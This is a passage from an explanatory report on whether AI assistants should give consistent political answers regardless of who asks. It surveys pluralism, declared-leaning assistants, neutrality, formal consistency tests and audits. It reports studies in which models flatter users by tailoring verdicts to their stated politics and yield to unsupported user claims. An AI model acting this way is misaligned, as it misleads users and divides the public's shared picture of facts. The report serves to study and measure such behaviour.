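Using smaller populations brings sampling error, even though it seems to solve this problem. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts groups of 15 survey respondents with groups of 350. If 60 percent of a group says yes, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 15 respondents and 5 with 350. A model could match the smaller sample exactly and still be far from the group's real opinion.

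The question or an explicit request has to determine the population, whatever its size, just as it has to determine the country when an assistant presents a range of views. An assistant that matched the spread of opinion in each asker's own party would be tailoring its answers to the asker.

### Reporting the percentages

An assistant can avoid the lottery by giving the whole distribution in one answer. It could tell everyone that, in a 2026 survey of registered US voters, 42 percent thought minimum wage rises reduce the number of jobs and 34 percent thought they do not. Both neighbors would then get the same answer and could check it against the survey. Because the answer specifies the population, a reader who cares more about Californians' views could ask for those instead.

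Reporting the percentages doesn't fit the definition of distributional pluralism, because the assistant gives the same answer every time instead of varying its answers in proportion to public opinion. But it keeps most of what makes proportion attractive, and it suits current models, which state percentages better than they sample from them. It also treats small minorities better. Ziems and colleagues worry that methods based on public opinion may silence marginalized views. If an assistant samples its verdicts, 95 percent of people who ask once won't hear a view that 5 percent of the public holds, whereas all of them can hear it if the assistant reports the percentages.

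The percentages should come from a real survey where one exists. The models in Liu and colleagues' study gave percentages that were more evenly spread than people's actual answers, and GPT-4o-mini's estimates in Gong and colleagues' study were also slightly too even. An assistant that relied on these estimates would tend to make the public look more divided than it is.

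## The case for several assistants with declared leanings

Newspaper readers usually know whether a paper leans left or right, so they can discount what they read or buy a second paper. Some researchers want AI assistants to work the same way, with several that differ openly instead of one that claims to speak to everybody. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces a speech in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case at a United Nations conference. LeCun said that no AI system is unbiased, and that people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

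Supporters of having several assistants with declared leanings argue that no assistant can be fully neutral, and that a single answer for everyone gives too much power to whoever controls it and spreads its mistakes to the whole public.

### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also a position. Saying nothing tends to favor whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality rests on values that not everyone shares, such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because training texts and human raters bring in biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

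Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Approximation | What it involves | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | The user may miss something they need |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Setting out all reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
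| Output transparency | Labeling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | No personalization |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System transparency | Disclosing an assistant's overall leanings | Disclosure doesn't remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many assistants with different biases | Contradictory answers, some from unsafe systems |

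Uniform neutrality includes audience consistency, but also requires an assistant to treat similar subjects alike, for instance by expressing similar sentiments about Trump and Obama. Neutrality through diversity is the newspaper model, and it depends on system transparency because readers can't balance leanings they don't know about. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely disclose these leanings. They suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show an assistant's economic and social leanings separately and list their possible sources, with different versions for different countries.

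The impossibility of neutrality is a weaker argument for having several assistants than it first appears. It gives a developer a reason to disclose an assistant's leaning, but an assistant can lean one way and still be consistent, so the argument doesn't show that the public needs a second one. Nor does it show that all answers are equally partisan. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides. An answer approved by 60 percent of each side would be more neutral than one approved by 80 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other. A developer can aim for this standard even if complete neutrality is impossible.

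### Who controls the single answer

The second ground is the more serious objection to audience consistency. Many assistants could each be consistent across audiences, but consistency helps fact-checking and deliberation most when opponents consult the same assistant. One company then decides what both sides hear.

An owner can change an assistant's answers overnight. In July 2025 a user of the social network X asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) recounts reporters' finding that Grok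 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering divisive questions.

Politicians also worry about owners' influence, though not always equally about every owner. US Vice President JD Vance warned in December 2026 that AI developers "will embed their worldview into every search" (quoted in webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). He named Musk as a possible exception. *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) criticizes this because Musk is the owner who has been caught adjusting a chatbot's politics.

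A government could also capture a dominant assistant, perhaps through a law that requires neutrality. Neutrality has no agreed definition, so officials would have to write one, and they could choose one that suits them. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that regulators require transparency and prevent monopolies instead. It draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks that democracy needs open competition between opposing views and that claims of neutrality suppress it.

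This argument supports having several owners, not tailoring answers to each audience. An owner whose assistant tailors its answers has just as much control, and can also send each group a different message without the others noticing.

### The example of network television

The United States has had a period when most people got their news from a few similar sources. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at the dinner hour showed one of three network newscasts, according to a history cited in Matthews's *Pro-social media*. The networks relied heavily on politicians and other official sources, which gave the impression that everyone important held views within a narrow range. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South.

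Matthews still sees advantages in that period. Americans broadly shared a picture of events, so it mattered when the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite came out against the Vietnam War. Matthews expects language models to bring people's pictures of the world closer together again, and gives an example. After an immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many of the conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers.

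The comparison also counts against the newspaper model. Network television had three competing owners and still produced a narrow consensus. Matthews explains that a channel gains by standing out among dozens of others but has little reason to when there are only three. A handful of assistants with similar training data could converge in the same way, so separate ownership may not be enough to produce variety.

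### Fewer ideas and fixed meanings

A consensus can also narrow the range of ideas. In *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, Ghafouri (2025) treats variation in a society's ideas as a kind of capital. Groups whose members think differently tend to solve complex problems better than uniform groups. Influential scientific papers tend to combine mostly conventional material with a few unusual elements, which people can only use if they are still in circulation.

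According to Ghafouri, AI reduces variation because models favor probable text, which pulls their answers toward the average, and people often accept those answers. They do so when the expected benefit, minus the effort, is greater than that of working something out themselves, and accepting an answer takes almost no effort. Activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 16 percent in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, which is one sign that people are turning to AI for answers.

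But Ghafouri also argues that uniformity within each field could increase variety overall. If AI explains biology and economics in the same plain format, an economist can more easily borrow an idea from biology. This depends on people questioning and recombining what they read rather than simply accepting it. The studies behind the theory mostly concern writing and creative work, and they compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they don't show that a consistent assistant reduces variation more than one that tailors its answers. An answer that sets out several views might even introduce people to ideas they wouldn't otherwise encounter.

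A single answer can also damage words that are useful because they are vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. Slogans such as "we are the 99%" bring together people with different grievances, and diplomats deliberately leave treaty clauses open so that rival states can sign. In the minimum wage debate, a union and a church might campaign together for "a living wage" without agreeing on the amount. If everyone asked the same assistant what the phrase means and got one figure, the partners might discover a disagreement they had managed to work around. Repeated often enough, that figure could also become the default meaning, making the question harder to reopen.

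Several assistants with different leanings could cause the opposite problem, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe. If one assistant tells its users that "equality" means equal treatment under the law and another tells its users that it means equal opportunity, the two groups may argue without realizing that they are using the word differently. An assistant can avoid both problems by giving everyone the same list of a disputed term's main meanings.

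### Whether a shared error is easier to correct

Supporters of a single answer can reply that everyone can see its mistakes. If an assistant tells the whole public that California's wage law eliminated no jobs, Clemens and colleagues can object once, and a correction will reach everyone who asks afterwards. When each user gets a different answer, nobody knows how many people received the false one.

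Wikipedia offers some support for this reply. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) cites research showing that Wikipedia articles are less biased when they have been revised more often. But Wikipedia's readers can edit what they see. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, is just as public, yet it has not reviewed users' proposed edits since about April 2026. Television broadcasts were public too, but the networks' consensus on civil disobedience in the South shifted only when the mood of the country did.

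People also have to notice an error before they can correct it, and a different answer from a rival source can alert them. Suppose three assistants each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three will be wrong on only one question in a thousand, so when one is wrong, another will almost always contradict it. But if all three rely on one source for the same half of the questions, and that source is also right 90 percent of the time, they will all be wrong on about 5 percent of questions.

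Real assistants do share sources. The Ballot Brief is a website that one person built with AI to influence chatbots' election answers. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, reports that it appeared in 22 percent of ChatGPT's answers to the Washington Post's election questions and 75 percent of Microsoft Copilot's. Claude relied on established voter guides at first but frequently linked to the site in a second round of tests.

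An assistant's sources may have leanings that it doesn't disclose. The ratings company NewsGuard examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site designed to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Readers would not have learned this from a label describing an assistant's general politics.

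### Whether Grok and Arya match their branding

Few assistants now come close to the newspaper model. The most likely candidates are Grok and Gab AI's Arya, an assistant from the conservative social network Gab. Grok has a conservative reputation but doesn't declare a leaning. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces Grok 4's standing instructions, which call for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions.

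Tests of Grok's politics have given conflicting results. In 2025 Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. On the Political Compass, Grok had moved to the right since earlier testing, but the Pew Research Center's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played scenarios from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that some evaluations place Grok among the left-leaning majority of models, while others find it the only right-leaning one.

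Arya matches its branding better. Brookings found it the most conservative of the seven on both quizzes, and it rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But its answers differed on 42.5 percent of the questions when the researchers asked each one three times. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets, yet Pew's quiz placed it on the "outsider left". Brookings attributes this to Truth Search's reliance on Perplexity, a general-purpose AI search engine.

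Quizzes are a crude measure of how an assistant behaves in ordinary use. But even in the Washington Post's test, which used written answers, the models marketed as conservative cited left-leaning arguments more often on average (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A leaning may also fail to carry over to another country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that the output of six chatbots tested before Sweden's 2026 election tended to converge toward the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats.

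Grokipedia shows how misleading a simple label could be. xAI presents it as less biased than Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos used a classifier to estimate whether the author of each sentence in politicians' biographies seemed to support conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's version read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for about nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians tended to have more conservative-sounding biographies on both sites, but this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Its biographies read as more liberal than Wikipedia's for the most liberal politicians and more conservative for the most conservative ones.

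Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. The classifier can't reliably tell an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's views, so some of the effect may come from fuller descriptions. But if the pattern is real, neither "conservative" nor "neutral" would describe Grokipedia accurately.

Grok also changes its answers with the user. Timoneda found that, on abortion, it accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. An older version, Grok 3, accommodated liberals as well. A liberal user would therefore learn little about what to expect from a "leans right" label, and the label could become outdated with the next release.

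### What readers gain from knowing the leaning

If developers solved these problems and every assistant had an accurate label, readers could discount each assistant's answers for its leaning, as they do with newspapers. The earlier model of mirroring shows how much this would help. Suppose a left-leaning assistant gives the left's preferred answer half the time regardless of the evidence, and otherwise reports a judgment that is right 90 percent of the time. A right-leaning assistant does the same for the right, and the two assistants' judgments are independent.

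A left-leaning reader who consults only the left-leaning assistant gets the same evidence as from an assistant that mirrors them half the time, with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 when the assistant agrees with them and 9 when it disagrees. But when the leaning is declared, the reader knows which answers to discount. Outsiders can also measure the leaning once and publish it, because it is the same for every user.

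If the reader consults both assistants and they agree, one of them has gone against its own side, and the likelihood ratio is 1.7 × 9, or about 15.5. A reader who began 60 percent confident in the answer they both give can now be 96 percent confident. But the two agree on only about 45 percent of questions, and when they disagree the reader learns nothing. Overall, the reader is right about 75 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as with their own side's assistant alone. The second assistant mainly shows them which answers deserve confidence. With one assistant that had no leaning and the same 90 percent accuracy, they would be right 90 percent of the time.

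If the public can get an accurate assistant that doesn't lean, several openly partisan ones are therefore a poor substitute. They are more useful as protection in case no such assistant is available. The benefit of being able to discount a declared leaning may also be smaller in practice. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which biased models influenced even the political decisions of people who knew about the bias.

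The formal definition of neutrality through diversity doesn't guarantee useful variety either. It requires the variance of the assistants' answers to exceed some threshold *k*:

Var({*M*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)}) > *k*,

where *M*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the answer of assistant *i* to question *x*. A group of assistants that ranged from slightly left to far left could pass. So could a group whose answers varied mainly by chance, as many of Arya's did. Readers need assistants whose leanings are stable and fall on different sides.

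### Consistent assistants and a divided public

Each assistant in such a system could be perfectly consistent across its own users, but the public would still lack a common source if people chose assistants that shared their views. If 80 percent of people on each side used their own side's assistant and the rest used the other side's, two opponents picked at random would use the same one only 32 percent of the time. The answers people heard would again depend on their politics, this time because of which assistant they chose rather than an assistant's guesses about their views.

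That is still better than covert tailoring. People would know they had chosen a partisan source, and anyone could ask the other assistant the same question and see what their opponents were hearing. A fact-checker could examine two public answers instead of millions of private ones. But neither side would have much reason to trust the other's assistant to settle a dispute. Brookings opposes building deliberately conservative models for a related reason, arguing that they would further polarize an already divided information environment.

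A single product could instead show several declared perspectives side by side. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes chatbots that present several personas at once, each with its own opinions or expertise and usually with the same model behind them. If everyone saw the same personas, people who disagree would share a source and could still compare openly partisan answers. Ghosh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such designs with users. One company would also write the case for every side, and could make one side's persona less persuasive than the others.

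LeCun proposes dividing that control by having many countries and institutions train an open model together, which each could then adapt to its own values. Groups without large budgets could then build their own assistants more easily. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that products built on the same model may come to give similar answers, so an error in the shared model could still reach users of every assistant based on it.

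## Which parts of an answer must stay the same whoever asks

The five positions disagree partly because they concern different parts of an answer. People who want one answer for everybody are mostly thinking of facts and verdicts. Supporters of personalization are often thinking of length and technical level, and Overton pluralism concerns which views appear in an answer. Separating these parts makes it easier to see where the positions really conflict.

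### Seven layers

Suppose a union member and a restaurant owner both ask an assistant whether California's $20 fast-food wage did more harm than good. The answers they get could differ in any of seven ways.

| Layer | How it could differ between the two askers |
|---|---|
| Stated facts | One reads that prices rose, the other that they didn't |
| Confidence | The law "may have" cost jobs for one and "almost certainly" did for the other |
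| Choice and order of facts | One reads about Reich's finding of no job losses first, the other about Clemens and colleagues' finding that jobs were lost |
| Sources | The same figure comes from a union report for one and a business newspaper for the other |
| Views listed | Opposition to any legal minimum wage appears in only one answer |
| Verdict | More good than harm for one, more harm than good for the other |
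| Whether it answers | One gets an answer, the other a polite refusal |

It is easiest to argue that the facts should stay the same. Marchal and colleagues suggest treating a common baseline of verifiable knowledge as a public good that democracies need. How certain an answer makes each claim sound should also stay the same. They want AI systems to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. An assistant might tell the owner that the law cut jobs, and tell the union member that one group of economists estimates that it did. Both statements rest on the same study, but only the owner has reason to think the matter is settled.

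An assistant can change how much confidence it expresses without agreeing with the user. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of someone who is nearly certain that a deal will fall through but tells an optimistic boss that there is still hope. The speaker has moved part of the way toward the boss's view without endorsing it.

To measure this, Botas and colleagues have language models judge how likely a text makes a claim sound. The judges estimate what a person who wrote the text would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. They do this for the user's message (*v*) and the assistant's reply (*c*), over many messages about the same claim, and fit the line

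log-odds(*c*) = α + β × log-odds(*v*).

Here α is the assistant's confidence when the user sounds undecided, and β is how far the assistant follows the user. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100, so an assistant whose confidence doesn't depend on the user's opinion scores 0. Suppose an assistant with a score of 20 treats the job question as a toss-up when the user sounds undecided. It would sound about 61 percent sure of job losses to a user who seemed 90 percent sure of them, and 39 percent sure to a user who seemed 10 percent sure, without giving either user a flat yes or no.

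The choice of facts can tilt an answer in which every sentence is true. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, use AI judges to flag four kinds of tilt:

- treating one position as the only defensible one
- using loaded contrasts, or hedging one side's claims more than the other's
- leaving out one side's facts or arguments
- making moral judgments that go beyond the evidence.

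An answer that cited Clemens and colleagues but not Reich would probably get the flag for omission. Two answers that cited both in opposite orders might get no flag, because the judges look at one answer at a time. A tester has to compare answers to find out whether the order depends on who is asking. An assistant can use any order, even a random one, as long as the asker's politics don't affect it.

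Sources are a harder case, because an outlet that the reader trusts may make a true claim more persuasive. The bot in Proma and colleagues' experiment chose its sources partly for this reason. But if the owner and the union member get different sources, neither sees the other's evidence. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the original study and let any additional source vary. Developers' tests may not cover the choice of sources at all. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) leaves out behavior tied to web search, because separate systems retrieve and select the sources.

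The remaining layers don't require an assistant to answer. It can decline to say whether a raise for many is worth some lost jobs, provided it declines for everyone. OpenAI counts it as bias when a model presents a political opinion as its own, whoever is asking. Selective refusal is the hardest difference for users to detect because, as Timoneda points out, someone who gets no answer can't know that another user got one.

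### The formal condition

Timoneda's notation gives the condition for consistency as

π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *u*, *t*) = π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *t*) for every *u*.

As before, *u* is the user's inferred political identity and *t* is the topic. The policy π gives the probability of each combination of engagement (*e*, whether the system takes a position), stance (*s*) and transmission (*τ*). The vertical bar means "given". Transmission is whatever a response conveys without stating a position, including how the system answers a related question later.

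A system is consistent across audiences if someone who knows the topic could predict its behavior just as well without knowing anything about the user. A newspaper's editorial policy always meets this condition. Most assistants probably fall somewhere between meeting it and depending completely on the user.

The notation doesn't separate all seven layers. The verdict is *s*, but facts, confidence, selection, sources and views have no symbols of their own, and *τ* covers them only in part. A stricter condition would put all seven layers to the left of the bar. Timoneda also counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without endorsing either. By that standard, an assistant that gave everyone a full but neutral account of the minimum wage dispute would be refusing, although its users would learn a great deal. That is a reason to treat giving a verdict and giving an answer as separate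 layers.

The condition catches differences that an average hides. Timoneda shows this with a scale for abortion, and the same reasoning works for the minimum wage. Let 0 mean that the $20 wage did only harm and 10 that it did only good, and suppose that half the askers oppose the law and half support it. Consider three assistants:

- A refuser declines to judge, whoever asks. Researchers typically score a refusal at the midpoint, so its average is 5.
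- A fixed centrist tells everyone that the good and the harm roughly balance. Its average is 5.
- A mirror gives opponents an answer that scores 1 and supporters an answer that scores 9. Its average is also 5.

The refuser and the centrist meet the condition, but the mirror does not. Declining to judge a dispute, as the refuser does, is still different from calling it a draw, as the centrist does. An assistant that gave supporters the centrist's answer and refused opponents would also average 5, but it would break the condition because it would answer only supporters. The mirror's average also depends on the mix of askers. If 70 percent of them opposed the law, the average would fall to 3.4 without any change in the assistant.

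### Comparing groups with repeats

The natural test is to keep the question the same and change one thing about the asker. Fu, Meng and colleagues vary two things separately by adding a political profile of the user, a first-person opinion, both or neither to the same short news item. They pair every profile with both left-leaning and right-leaning opinions, including unlikely combinations, to separate the effect of a conservative profile from that of a conservative opinion. A model's sensitivity to one didn't necessarily predict its sensitivity to the other, so a model that passes one test may fail the other.

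A difference within a pair of answers may be due to chance, so the tester has to compare how much answers differ between groups with how much they differ when one person asks repeatedly. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *ConsistencyAI*. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, making each request on behalf of 100 different personas, and then repeated one request 100 times for a single persona. They used software to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and to calculate how similar the answers were. If answers to different personas are less alike than repeated answers to one, the gap is an estimate of how much the persona affects the answers.

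The repeats covered only one persona and one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food, so they are a weak baseline for the other topics. A sound test would repeat every question, since answers about housing costs may vary more from one repeat to the next than answers about food, whoever asks.

The tester also needs to know whether chance could have produced the gap. *Don't Change My View* uses a permutation test to compare a model's answers under two sets of standing instructions, and the same method works for two askers. Suppose the owner and the union member each ask about the wage law ten times, and the average scores of the answers they get differ by 2 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The tester splits the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten and records the gap between the groups' average scores. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often random groups differ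 by 2 points or more. If only one split in a hundred produces a gap that large, chance is an unlikely explanation.

With enough repeats, however, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. A trivial change in how they wrote the question raised the share of "yes" answers from about 87 to 95 percent. With 168,700 answers to each version, a standard test found the difference statistically significant, though nobody would call it a change in the model's position on Fisher. Testers should therefore report the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance, as *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) does.

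Acharyya and colleagues go further and compare the answer under test with answers to a whole set of equivalent wordings. For yes-or-no questions, their measure is

*T* = min<sub>*j*</sub> |*p*<sub>*j*</sub> − *p*′|,

where *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of "yes" answers to wording *j* and *p*′ is the share for the question under test. The test reports a difference only if *T* exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose five neutral ways of asking whether the wage law cut jobs get a "yes" between 58 and 70 percent of the time. A figure of 66 percent for the restaurant owner would be within the range that rewording produces. A figure of 85 percent would be 15 points from the nearest wording and would need another explanation. The drawback is that a model that is very sensitive to wording has a wide range, in which real tailoring can hide. Adding more wordings also makes the test less likely to catch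 a real difference.

If an assistant refuses to answer some members of each group, comparing the verdicts it did give may also be misleading. Timoneda therefore reports refusals separately and, as a check, recalculates the results with every refusal scored at whichever end of the scale most weakens the apparent mirroring.

### What may change with the request

An asker's identity should change none of the seven layers, unless it includes a fact that changes the question. "Am I owed $20 an hour?" depends on where the asker works and for whom. "Should I take a job at a fast-food chain?" depends on what other work they could get, and a question about the law depends on the country. Writing a fact into the question tests whether it counts. In Timoneda's notation, this moves the fact from *u* to *t*, and the condition still applies. Anyone who asks whether a cook at a large Californian chain is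 owed $20 an hour should get the same answer, whether they are a cook or an owner, a Democrat or a Republican. Party membership usually fails this test, because "Did the wage law cut jobs, for a Republican?" makes no sense.

The level and style of an answer may also vary with the asker. Marchal and colleagues see promise in systems that adapt their teaching to what a person knows, and Banyas and colleagues think some differences by age may be desirable. When Banyas and colleagues asked about security at the US-Mexico border, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave personas under 21 a simpler answer that compared border documents to a library card. Their measure counted this as a divergence because an analogy changes the embedding. A similarity score alone can't distinguish a simpler explanation from a different account. Simplification still has to be even-handed. An explanation for a child could leave out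 both studies of fast-food jobs or describe both in a sentence, but it shouldn't keep only one.

When a user states an opinion, the assistant can reasonably address it first. The answer should probably begin with a correction if the owner writes that the law wiped out half of all fast-food jobs, or if the union member writes that prices didn't rise. The order differs because the users made different claims, and anyone who made the same claim should get the same correction. Both complete answers should give the same facts, with the same confidence and the same verdict if there is one.

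The same rule applies to memory. Fu, Meng and colleagues put the user's profile into the model's standing instructions, which is similar to how memory supplies information. An answer with memory on should match the answer with memory off, except in level, style and any facts about the user that the question depends on. If the assistant remembers that someone owns a restaurant, it may use this when they ask whether to raise their prices, but it should ignore it when they ask how the law affected employment across the state.

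Rewording a question can change its meaning, which makes it hard to judge whether the answer should stay the same. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, distinguish two kinds of rewording. One swaps a politically loaded term, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", in an otherwise identical question. The other builds in a different premise, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. They caution that even swapped terms may carry different assumptions. When the premise changes, a different answer may show that the model engaged with the premise rather than changed its view of the policy.

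"Did the minimum wage hike cut jobs?" and "Did the minimum wage increase cut jobs?" mean the same thing and should get the same answer. "Did it raise incomes?" is a different question and should get a different answer, but that answer should also be the same for everyone. Under a similar OpenAI rule for slanted prompts, the model may mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and factual grounding must not change with the slant.

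Changing the language of a question should affect the answer less than changing its wording, since a faithful translation is the same question. Yet Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. An assistant may add sources in the asker's language, and it may need to know which country a question concerns if the asker doesn't specify one. Neither is a reason to change the verdict on California's wage law, which is named in the question. Many people in California speak Spanish at home, and if an assistant gave them a different verdict, it would divide the state's debate by language.

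### New arguments and pressure

Consistency can't mean that an assistant never changes its answer during a conversation. Users sometimes offer good arguments, and a useful source takes them into account. But many users simply repeat themselves or get annoyed. One way to separate an argument from pressure is to require that the same argument move the answer equally, whoever offers it. Let Δ(*a*, *u*) be how far argument *a* moves the answer when person *u* offers it. The rule is then

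Δ(*a*, *u*) = Δ(*a*, *v*) for any two people *u* and *v*.

Insistence without an argument gives the assistant nothing new to consider, so it should move the answer by zero.

Dube finds that any estimate of the law's effect on jobs, including Clemens and colleagues', depends heavily on which places are used to estimate what would have happened in California without the law. If this finding makes the assistant less sure of job losses when the union member cites it, it should do so equally when the owner cites it. The assistant can still consider what people know firsthand. An owner's report of cutting three jobs is part of the argument, and it should count the same whether the owner is a Republican or a Democrat, and whether or not the owner is the one using the assistant.

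The closest existing test uses bare claims rather than full arguments. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that they normally answered correctly. Each prompt included a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, attributed to the user, a neutral third party or a credible source such as an expert. Credible sources influenced the models most, which is reasonable. But an unsupported claim influenced them more when it came from the user than from the neutral third party, which the rule forbids. The user's influence was about the same when the prompt said only a private grader would see the answer. The models may therefore be giving too much weight to what users tell them, rather than adjusting their answers to please whoever will read them.

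An assistant that never changed its answers would satisfy the rule trivially, because every argument would have zero effect. In a further test by Shapira and colleagues, half the suggested answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of users' suggestions, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted only 27 percent of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to flattery was just reluctance to change an answer. The rule must therefore also require that stronger evidence change an answer more than weaker evidence does.

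On a well-studied question, users will seldom raise an argument that a good assistant hasn't already considered. Mentioning Reich's paper should barely change an answer that already takes it into account. If an argument justifies a new answer, the original left something out, and the next person who asks should get the improved version without having to argue for it. Otherwise, people who push back would get a different account from people who accept the first reply, even though the assistant treated every argument equally.

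### Where the five positions part

None of the five positions supports giving two people different facts because of a guess about their politics. They disagree most about verdicts on questions of value, which bounded personalization would allow to vary if the user knows about the variation and can control it. Several positions leave unclear whether confidence, order and sources may vary. The evidential argument for consistency applies to all three, since a change in any of them can lead two readers to different conclusions about jobs. The table shows what each position implies for people who ask the same question.

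| Position | Must be the same | May differ | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for everyone | All seven layers | Level and style | Whether refusing everyone is acceptable |
| Answers fitted to the person | Factual accuracy and safety-critical information | Level and style; verdicts on value questions, if the user knows and has control | Confidence, choice and order of facts, sources, and whether it answers |
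| One answer with the range of reasonable views | Settled facts and the views listed, with no verdict where reasonable views differ | Level and style | Confidence, order, space given to each view, and sources |
| Matching a population's opinions | The probability of each answer | The answer a particular person gets, including its verdict, by chance | Whether settled facts are exempt from sampling |
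| Several assistants with declared leanings | All seven layers, among users of the same assistant | Choice of facts, sources, views and verdict, between assistants | Whether all the assistants must agree on settled facts |

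## How far today's assistants change their answers with the asker

Researchers have tested most of the leading model families for tailoring, and all the main audits found some on political questions, but the amount varied widely. In one audit, a single sentence about the user's politics moved six models from the Democratic side of most questions to the Republican side. In another, switching on memory in real ChatGPT accounts moved the average answer by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Both results can be right, because the researchers gave the models different information about the asker and requested different kinds of answer.

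### When users state their politics

For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put questions from three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses in April 2026. The main comparison used the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and the models had to answer with a single letter. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

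Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether the models' answer to each question was closer to the answers Democrats or Republicans had given Pew. When askers didn't introduce themselves, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of questions. This fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Claiming to be conservative moved answers about eight times as far as claiming to be progressive, probably in large part because the models' usual answers were already close to those of Democrats.

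These percentages make the change in a typical answer look bigger than it was, because an answer counts as closer to Democrats however small the margin, and a modest shift can flip it. The average distance from Democrats' answers rose by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly half a step on a question with four options. That is still far more than chance would produce, since repeated runs of the same prompt typically varied by only about 0.02.

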